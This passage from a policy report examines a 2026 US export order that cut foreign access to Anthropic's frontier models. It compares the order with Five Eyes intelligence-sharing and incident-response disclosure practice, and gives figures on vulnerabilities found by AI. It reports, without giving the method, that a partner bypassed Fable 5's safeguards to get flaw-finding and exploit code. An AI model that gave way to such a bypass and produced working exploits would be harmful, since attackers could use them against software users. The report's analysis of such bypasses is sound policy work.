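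Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority plausible. The later analyses, written with access to the text, are more sceptical, and their case against applying the order to ordinary foreign users looks stronger. But even an ally with a good legal argument would have lost the service on the first evening, because Anthropic obeyed within hours while disputing the decision. Litigation was little help either, since Legion's suit was only a week old when Lutnick lifted the controls.

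### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, as Rozenshtein reports it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that this method could produce a working "cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

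Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had seen the flaws in a demonstration and called them minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic added that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

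Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale, and tested only the technique that Amazon had reported. The company accepted that someone would probably find a universal bypass one day, so the government had reason to take the report seriously and ask for a fix. But the order took a useful tool from defenders in allied countries, and if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, Chinese intelligence could still get that capability from a Chinese company.

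The bypass is also a poor explanation for the order's treatment of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to approved partners. The risk was that a partner might pass its access on. Semafor reported that US officials worried about partners too close to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company, and Lutnick's second letter refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks". If that was the concern, the department could have removed the one company it distrusted and left the others connected.

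Politics may have influenced the order. The Pentagon was still in litigation with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber capabilities.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by one standard. They also asked whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. They requested answers by 26 June.

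At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Nobody at the State Department therefore had to consider how the order would affect allies before it went out.

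Kessler's answer may not settle the legal question, because he was describing the procedure for is-informed letters and Lutnick had also relied on the power over emerging technology. The House members had asked whether that power separately requires interagency review and public notice.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the reported call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm the call and said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's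 policies before paying for more enforcement.

Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme. The scheme, created by an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government is thus using the order that cut off foreign users as a threat to other developers, whose foreign customers have to take that threat into account too.

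### Allied defenders and their governments

The order probably interrupted less allied security work than the headlines suggested. Mythos 5 had been released only three days earlier, and most of the foreign partners invited on 2 June were still working to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Fable 5 was widely available abroad, but its filters blocked much of what a security team would ask. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger of depending on foreign models as a future one, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

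The loss was larger for those planning ahead. Government institutes abroad could not test the model their own banks and utilities would soon face. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting them out weakened the evidence needed to handle a shared crisis. A utility that had meant to rebuild its patching around Mythos now had a reason to hesitate.

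Security professionals objected within two days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for judging AI risk. The letter soon had more than 120 signatories, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Their argument assumes that attackers already have tools nearly as good. Anthropic's test results support this for the technique Amazon found, but they do not show that other models match everything Mythos 5 can do.

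The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but an unnamed source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries together. Britain had an unusually good claim, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

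Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to carry on without diversifying suppliers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He compared this with his effort to reduce Canada's dependence on trade with the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canada's exports. Buying from a second American company would not have solved his problem, because OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 later that month began with partners that the US government had approved.

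Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was more critical at the G7 summit on 17 June. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". According to Newsday (2026), he warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government turned access off like a light switch. He asked for cooperation between security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation failed. In its note *Dependence Day?* (2026), France's AI and Digital Council had already treated the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

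The order mainly damaged confidence in Washington's decisions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between European and American cyber teams remained strong after years of joint operations.

### What the order proved about revocation

Before June 2026, it was a planning assumption that the United States might cut off an ally's access to AI. That month, it cut off every ally within hours, through one letter. Neither close security ties nor Britain's help with testing earned an exemption. When access returned, the United States gave priority to its own institutions.

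The order was reversed quickly, but a similar one might last longer. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the order also cut off American companies, and many of the loudest complaints came from Americans. Anthropic now checks the identity of everyone who applies to use Mythos directly. With those records, it could probably obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, and there would then be much less domestic pressure to end it.

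One case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen. The order came during a bitter dispute between the administration and one company, and another developer might have resolved the matter informally. The order is also not evidence that Washington would use access to coerce its allies, since Washington asked them for nothing and the reported fear was about China. It is also unclear how much harm a long cut-off would do. In June most allied users had been without the best model for less than three weeks, and they still had good alternatives. A utility that had built its defences around Mythos for a year and then lost it during an attack would be much worse off.

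## Signals-intelligence sharing among the Five Eyes and their partners

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, pool much of their signals intelligence, which is what states learn by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. No other group of governments has shared so sensitive a capability for so long, so the Five Eyes is an obvious model for giving allies dependable access to defensive AI. But Britain could not get an exemption from the June order, even though Washington had by then been sharing intelligence with it for eighty years.

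Five Eyes intelligence sharing is based on an agreement that American and British officials signed on 5 March 1946, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. They first called it BRUSA and later UKUSA, and its text stayed secret until 2010.

### Sharing as the default

The fullest version of the agreement is in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a bundle of papers that includes a revision from October 1956. The revision is a fair guide to what Britain and the United States agreed in 1946. The officials who made it changed as little as they could, and its main clauses closely match those of NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from four months before the signing.

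The United States and Britain agreed to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications, including interception, codebreaking and translation. Either side can exclude something from the exchange only if the other agrees. Either may withhold a method or technique without the other's consent when its special interests require it, provided that it notifies the other and describes what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. Under an appendix, each side sends the other its raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request".

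The 1956 text of the intelligence pact defines a foreign country as any country outside the United States and the Commonwealth, so the exchange does not cover the partners' own communications. This is narrower than a promise never to intercept them, although AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes the agreement as a deal not to spy on one another.

An appendix from February 1946 (NSA, 1946) provided for a permanent committee to allocate codebreaking tasks so that the two sides would together cover everything. By 1955 the agencies considered it undesirable and impracticable, as a main principle, to make one side solely responsible for a major task, and instead exchanged proposals for avoiding duplication. They may have found a committee too slow. But the looser system also meant that neither side gave up a whole field of work to the other, which matters if the other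 side ever stops sharing.

Britain and the United States also follow common security rules. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) let each ministry adapt the wording to its needs but required all of them to work from the same regulations. Each government approves its own recipients, and both must approve any others. Each agency's liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the other that produce intelligence, except those holding material the two sides do not exchange.

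Either side may end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice. It has lasted so long mainly because both agencies kept getting something from it that they could not easily replace, rather than because of any legal guarantee.

### Second parties, third parties and the European groups

The five members call each other second parties. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) describes the agreement as extending to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. *ATIpper #7* (2017), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, argues that UKUSA has always had only two parties. That view is supported by the 1956 wording, under which Commonwealth countries other than the UK are not parties to the agreement, but are not third parties either, as long as they follow its rules on security and on dealing with outsiders.

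Canada, Australia and New Zealand had less generous terms than Britain. Canada made its own arrangement with Washington through an exchange of letters, and CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949) is the Canadian half. Each side could withhold anything whose release it judged harmful to its national interest, without the other's agreement. Australia and New Zealand worked through a joint centre in Melbourne, where Britain had technical control. The NSA decided which of the centre's tasks counted as shared work, and in special circumstances each agency could withhold material at its own discretion.

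Partners outside the Five Eyes are called third parties. The United States and Britain each need the other's consent to make an arrangement with a third party, and each must share the results with the other. The NSA deals with countries such as Germany and Norway one at a time, exchanging specific kinds of material for specific kinds of help. Third parties do not get the protection that second parties, the other four Five Eyes members, do. NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe the agency as able, and often willing, to target the communications of most third parties.

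The Five Eyes and nine European states (Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden) form SIGINT Seniors Europe, which journalists call the Fourteen Eyes. Five of the nine (Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden) also cooperate on interception and codebreaking through Maximator, a separate alliance dating from the 1970s.

The countries Anthropic reportedly chose for Mythos in June 2026 overlap heavily with the Fourteen Eyes. Leaving out the United States and Britain, the list includes ten of the group's twelve other members, all but Denmark and Norway. Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea are on the list but not in the group. I don't read much into the overlap, because Anthropic said it chose organisations by how many people an attack on their code could affect, and rich American allies tend to have companies whose code affects many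 people.

### Originator control

Originator control is the rule that a state may not pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the state that supplied it. Under the UKUSA appendix on Commonwealth countries, for instance, Britain could not give Australia a report that the Americans had produced unless the Americans agreed. Under the Canadian letter, the same idea applied inside a government, so the codebreakers could refuse to share a document with Washington if a ministry had limited its circulation.

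A state that discloses shared intelligence without the originator's consent risks receiving less of it afterwards. The British government faced this problem in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. English judges wanted to publish a short summary of what American officials had told British officials about his treatment. The foreign secretary argued that Washington might then reconsider what it shared. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

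AI model suppliers impose similar conditions by contract. Anthropic, for example, limits what security companies may show their clients. It can enforce those limits by reading its logs and closing a customer's account, but the NSA cannot see what a British official does with a paper report.

### When a partner has been cut off

New Zealand is the only one of the five that has lost a large part of its access. In 1984 its voters elected a Labour government that refused to admit nuclear-armed ships. The US Navy would not confirm or deny whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, so in early 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan. The United States cancelled military exercises and cut much of the intelligence it supplied, and in 1986 it suspended its obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS defence treaty. Australia could keep sharing its own reports, but originator control prevented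 it from passing on American ones to make up the loss.

Signals-intelligence work still continued. New Zealand remained a second party and in 1989 opened an interception station at Waihopai that was also useful to its partners. The remaining limits lasted until 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable. Washington thus restricted intelligence sharing for more than two decades to punish an ally over an unrelated policy, but it kept the exchange that served its own agencies.

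Ukraine had much less protection. It belongs to none of these groups, and it depends on American intelligence to warn it of Russian missiles. In March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. During the pause, Washington reportedly told allies not to pass American intelligence to Kyiv. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal for satellite images from the American company Maxar. Something very similar happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models fifteen months later, when the US government again decided who could log in to a private company's product.

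The United States reportedly threatened again in October 2026 to suspend intelligence sharing with Ukraine. CNN, citing two European officials, reported that Washington wanted Ukraine to stop its strikes on Russian energy sites and had also threatened to suspend European purchases of American weapons for Kyiv (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). Two days later the *Washington Post* reported a threat to cut off all intelligence at once (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*, 2026).

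Ukrainian and American officials disagree about whether Washington carried out the threat. Ukrainian officials said on 14 October that the Americans appeared to have stopped sharing some key intelligence (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). Zelensky then told NBC that the United States had briefly interrupted intelligence needed to detect ballistic missiles and had since restored it (EconoTimes, *US Resumes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine After Brief Pause*, 2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied that there had been any pause (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). A recipient of intelligence does not always know what it has stopped receiving, so both men may believe what they said. A customer who loses access to an AI model knows it, though the supplier could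 still tighten the model's filters without announcing it.

Allies collect intelligence that Washington wants, so they can also withhold it, and some have. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said publicly that they no longer told their American counterparts everything they once would have. The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. Rubio disputed that report as well. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among American allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence.

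### What a recipient of a model could pay with

Members of the Five Eyes contribute collection sites, language skills and staff in exchange for the intelligence they receive. A well-placed listening post can pick up signals that an American one cannot. Cooperation under UKUSA is meant to get the most from the "combined available facilities of both parties", which assumes that both have facilities to contribute.

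Most states that want Mythos can offer money, but that money goes to Anthropic, which already has more demand than it can easily serve, and gives them no influence over the Commerce Department. A state that wants a secure position would need to supply something that the US government or Anthropic would miss.

Britain has tried offering tests, but its AI Security Institute's work earned the country neither an exemption in June nor early access to Mythos 5.1. Developers value testing, but the United States has its own testing centre and can do without the British one for a few weeks.

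Data might be worth more, and there is a precedent for exchanging it for software. Under a 2013 deal, the NSA gave Germany's domestic intelligence service a copy of XKeyscore, its software for searching intercepted internet traffic, and the German service agreed to share data relevant to the NSA's work as far as it could. The German press published the terms two years later. For a cyber model, the equivalent data would be records of real attacks, and a country like Ukraine has many of them. But such records can identify citizens and show where networks are weak, so a government might reasonably hesitate to give them to a foreign company.

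Skilled labour looks like the most promising thing for a middle power to offer in return for defensive AI capability, because software maintainers are already struggling to patch the flaws that Anthropic reports. A middle power could pay engineers to confirm findings and write patches for widely used open-source software. It could also lend test copies of industrial equipment, which American researchers cannot always get. The supplier would benefit from this work every week and would lose that benefit if it cut the partner off. No government appears to have made such a deal, and volunteers who maintain software might not welcome patches from a foreign ministry.

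### Ownership, recall and leaks

The agencies that signed UKUSA could share intelligence because it belonged to their governments, whereas a frontier model belongs to a company. But officials in the 1950s also had to deal with privately owned technology. Under their arrangement, one agency could give, lend, sell or rent a device to the other, or otherwise make it available. Even if the lender had the right to use an invention for free, the borrower might owe royalties to the invention's owner. The US government could similarly buy a licence to Mythos that lets it extend access to allied agencies, paying Anthropic for each one. It would first have to negotiate that right and its terms with Anthropic.

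A clause that fits AI less well bars each side from passing information from intercepts to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents each time. This makes sense for diplomatic telegrams, but the organizations that most need defensive AI are banks, software vendors and water companies. Sharing a model only among cleared officials would not repair the commercial equipment these companies use, such as pump controllers.

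Intelligence also seems harder to take back than access to a model. Once Washington has sent Canberra a report, Australia knows what it said, whereas a developer can switch off hosted access in minutes. This difference is smaller for intelligence that loses its value quickly. A missile warning is useless an hour later, so a pause in sharing hurt Ukraine nearly as much as losing access to a hosted model would have. In both cases the recipient keeps what it has already received, such as an old report or an installed patch, but loses whatever it needed next.

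A signals-intelligence leak mainly harms the state that supplied the intelligence and its partners. If a government learns that someone has broken its cipher, it changes the cipher, and the state that broke it loses the source. A stolen AI model would still work for its owner, but the thief could also use it against anyone.

Signals agencies also make hacking tools, which can leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools, including the Windows exploit EternalBlue. A month later attackers used it to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many victims had not installed it. The NSA's failure to protect its own tool harmed its closest ally, so sharing is not the only source of risk to allies.

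Under UKUSA, when either side withholds a method, it has to tell the other and describe what it is withholding. This rule would transfer to AI with little change. In June 2026 the British learned of the order on Anthropic's models when everyone else did. A duty to notify could have given an allied hospital or bank time to move to another supplier, though it would not have kept the models available.

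### The joint statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, ten days after the order, the heads of six cyber security bodies in the Five Eyes countries signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had one signatory each, and the United States had two, from the NSA's cyber security directorate and CISA. The statement warned business leaders that frontier models would probably exceed industry's expectations for both attack and defence, and that this was months away.

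Their advice was mostly conventional, as they admitted. Organisations should disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They said operational systems with long update cycles, like those in a water plant, were especially exposed to delays in patching.

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, since attackers already do, but they named no models and offered no access to any. On the day they signed, Anthropic's two newest models were still switched off, so an Australian bank following the advice would have had to use an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. The agencies described their partnership as "deep and transparent", but the sharing they described was of information about threats.

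Little public evidence shows the alliance sharing frontier AI tools, though its older agreements would allow it to. Under the 1949 letter, for instance, the United States and Canada supply each other with any "machine aids" relevant to the other's tasks, and an AI model that helps find flaws would seem to qualify. The NSA has used Mythos, but no published account shows it giving a partner access. Because the alliance is so secretive, the lack of public evidence proves little about whether its members share such tools.

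In the known cases, such as Britain's early access to Mythos, allied governments got their tools from the companies.

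## How national incident-response teams share warnings and software flaws

Incident-response teams exchange material that is less secret than what signals agencies share, and they do so with many more countries. Each team, known as either a CERT or a CSIRT, handles computer security incidents for a country, a sector or a single organisation. For more than thirty years, these teams have exchanged warnings with colleagues in states that their own governments distrust. A supplier could keep a restricted model to itself and use the same channel to send every national team what the model finds.

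### From the Morris worm to FIRST

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt, and it reached perhaps 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then connected. Administrators worked out fixes within days but had trouble passing them on, partly because many sites had disconnected to protect themselves. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a permanent contact point, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

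Other agencies and countries then created their own teams. When another worm spread through NASA's network in October 1989, the teams coordinated badly, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). By January 2026 it had more than 820 member teams, including those of Google and Samsung and the national teams of Colombia and Australia, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). A slightly later count in SecurityBrief UK was more than 837 teams in 115 countries.

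The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) admits teams that existing members will vouch for, regardless of their countries' alliances, and China's national team is a member. FIRST does this because teams need contacts wherever attacks come from. An attack on a Polish bank, for example, may come through hijacked machines in Indonesia or China, and only someone there can get them cleaned up, so a Polish team needs a working contact in those countries whether or not the governments are friendly.

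The EU's CSIRTs network is much narrower. EU law created it in 2016 for the teams that member states appoint and for CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. ENISA provides the secretariat.

### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that, according to Anthropic, billions of devices use. When such a device connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed file that vouches for the site's identity. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, so an attacker could have put up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

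Once testers have confirmed a flaw like this, they check whether a fix already exists and report the flaw to the maintainers. By a convention called coordinated disclosure, both sides then keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready or the usual 90 days run out. This period is the embargo. If many companies' products contain the same code, a team such as CERT/CC can bring those companies into the embargo so that they release their fixes together.

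Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

The flaw also gets a number, CVE-2026-5194, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government money. A hospital in Brazil and a router maker in Taiwan can use the number to confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard rates it critical.

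Public advisories follow the patch. In South Korea, AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* reported that Anthropic had found flaws in wolfSSL and more than a dozen other products. Readers could act on it whether or not they had access to Mythos. But wolfSSL is built into devices such as routers and cars, whose owners must wait for the manufacturer to send out new software.

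### How far a warning may travel

Teams mark sensitive warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that began in the British government around 2000 and that FIRST now maintains.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know in order to protect themselves |
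| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A warning's Traffic Light Protocol label determines whether a national team can pass it on to a water company. The team can share an AMBER warning if the company is one of the organisations the team serves, but it cannot share a RED one. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Platform Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) is labelled CLEAR, so a foreign agency may copy it freely.

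The protocol works much like originator control among the Five Eyes, but it is not legally binding. A team that ignores a label risks only losing future warnings, and a team whose government orders it to hand over what it knows may have to comply.

### Where trust broke

FIRST is an American non-profit, so it must obey US sanctions and export rules. In 2019, after Washington restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, FIRST suspended Huawei's team. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended all its members from Russia and Belarus. Other members could still call those teams directly, but the forum no longer brought them together. US sanctions can therefore close a channel that is open to states that are not allies.

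Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that make network products for the Chinese market to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced the reports from the industry ministry to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also hacks foreign networks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to the authorities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

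Microsoft changed its early-warning programme because some countries, including China, require companies to report software flaws to the government. Since 2008 the programme has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft releases patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through its SharePoint software. The attacks began around the time the patches came out, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the details. No public evidence settled the question. In August the company stopped giving sample attack code to participants in countries with such reporting laws, who now get a written description when the patch comes out.

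On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its US government contract to run CVE, the American catalogue of software flaws, would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment. In May ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database, which EU law already required. The database assigns its own numbers but takes many of its entries from CVE. If CVE stopped, Europe would still have somewhere to publish flaws, but it would have to do much more of the cataloguing itself.

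### Sharing the findings instead of the model

Anyone can benefit from a patch without passing a security check. Anthropic's November list of published flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in dozens of countries, many of them in Africa, use to track disease and vaccination. None of the countries reportedly chosen for Mythos in June were African. Anthropic also lists flaws in open62541, software that industrial machines use to exchange data. A water company could depend on it without knowing.

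Published findings about software flaws are also harder to cut off than access to a model. The June order barred foreigners from two models, but US export rules do not cover published information, so an Australian bank could still read every published advisory. However, a supplier could stop looking for flaws in software that matters mainly abroad.

The main difficulty is timing. Sending an unpatched flaw, with a working demonstration, to every national team in FIRST would also give it to China's team. Waiting for the patch is safer but leaves national teams little time to act. The security company Mandiant reported in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

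A supplier could give national teams a partial warning during the embargo. The warning might name a product and advise operators to take it off the public internet until a given date, without describing the flaw. An attacker who saw it would still learn where to look, but would get much less help than from a full report. When the patch appears, the supplier could send full details to every team and mark the flaws attackers are most likely to use.

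### The flood of AI-found flaws

Figures from Anthropic's scans of open-source software show how hard it would be to act on the findings. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security developers, recorded the numbers of reports and patches that Anthropic gave in May. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
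| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from about 6% in May. But reports came in much faster than patches, at roughly 21 a day against three, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. That count overstates the danger somewhat, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers decide not to fix some real bugs. But the dashboard also leaves out the far larger number of flaws that Glasswing members found in their own products.

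A second backlog consists of confirmed flaws that have not yet been reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but the company says it and its partners have confirmed many other bugs they lack the capacity to report. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, warned in June that attackers might find and use some of the unreported bugs first.

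Many findings turn out to be less serious than they first appear. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, reviews Anthropic's public ledger as it stood around the start of September. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, but curl's lead developer judged only one to be a real vulnerability. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% is much higher partly because they count any real bug, even one that was already known or that the project will not fix.

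Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests some reports arrive too late to help. He could not reconcile the dashboard's count of 421 patches with the 202 fixes in the ledger.

The findings seem more useful to organisations that can also fix the code. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its scanning product, which then ran a weaker model than Mythos. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers. This weakens the case for sharing findings alone, because recipients must fix the flaws without the tool that could make the work easier.

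### Small teams and closed code

A national incident-response team seldom writes patches itself. It has to find out who in the country runs the affected software and persuade them to update it. Five thousand reports would overwhelm a team of ten people, who need to know which dozen affect the power company. The World Economic Forum's *2026 cyberthreats to watch and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reports widening gaps in cyber capability, based on data from 800 leaders. If suppliers sent every country the same findings, well-staffed teams would benefit far more, so poorer countries would need help sorting the findings as well as access to them.

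Middle powers could sort some of the published findings together. The British think tank Chatham House argued in June that they should build on the existing international network on AI risks, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, by sharing threat information and supporting cross-border response teams. It preferred this to aligning with either superpower, because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Although cooperation does not guarantee access either, a shared group of analysts could at least match the published findings to the software each member uses.

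Findings from open-source scans cannot help with code that nobody outside the country may see. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic examines open-source software, and closed software only with authorisation. A tax authority's payment system or a navy's control software is closed, and its owner is unlikely to authorise a scan. Even an output-only scan means sending the code to a foreign company, so the owner needs a model on its own premises, even if that model is weaker.

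Many owners of civilian code might let an outsider test it under controlled conditions. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as energy and health can test AI tools. If the platform lets them keep their code inside it, some may be able to use AI on software they would not send to a supplier.

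### The American clearinghouse

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covered both testing new models and pooling vulnerability information. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was to keep groups from duplicating each other's software scans, confirm the flaws they found, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The order does not mention any foreign government.

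According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, nearly two weeks late. The White House (2026) presented it as a defence of American infrastructure. But it receives reports through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC. Cybersecurity Dive says anyone can use VINCE to report a flaw, so a Kenyan researcher could submit one. Since much of the work concerns open-source code, the resulting patches would help users everywhere.

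Allied teams would gain more from seeing the government's list of which flaws to fix first, because the list can draw on intelligence about what hackers are trying to attack. The published plans promise this information to American agencies and companies. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and foreign partners issued joint guidance on disclosure programmes in the same week. The guidance is useful but does not give the partners a share in the clearinghouse.

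Gold Eagle may struggle even to serve Americans. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who could steal in one place what they would otherwise have to collect from more than a thousand projects. An international store would carry the same risk, and giving more governments access would increase it.

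The legal protection for companies that share information through Gold Eagle is also uncertain. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, stresses the liability and antitrust protections in a 2015 law, which Congress had extended only until 30 September 2026. American companies would probably need at least as much protection under any scheme that sends their findings to foreign teams.

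### The proposal for an AI threat fusion centre

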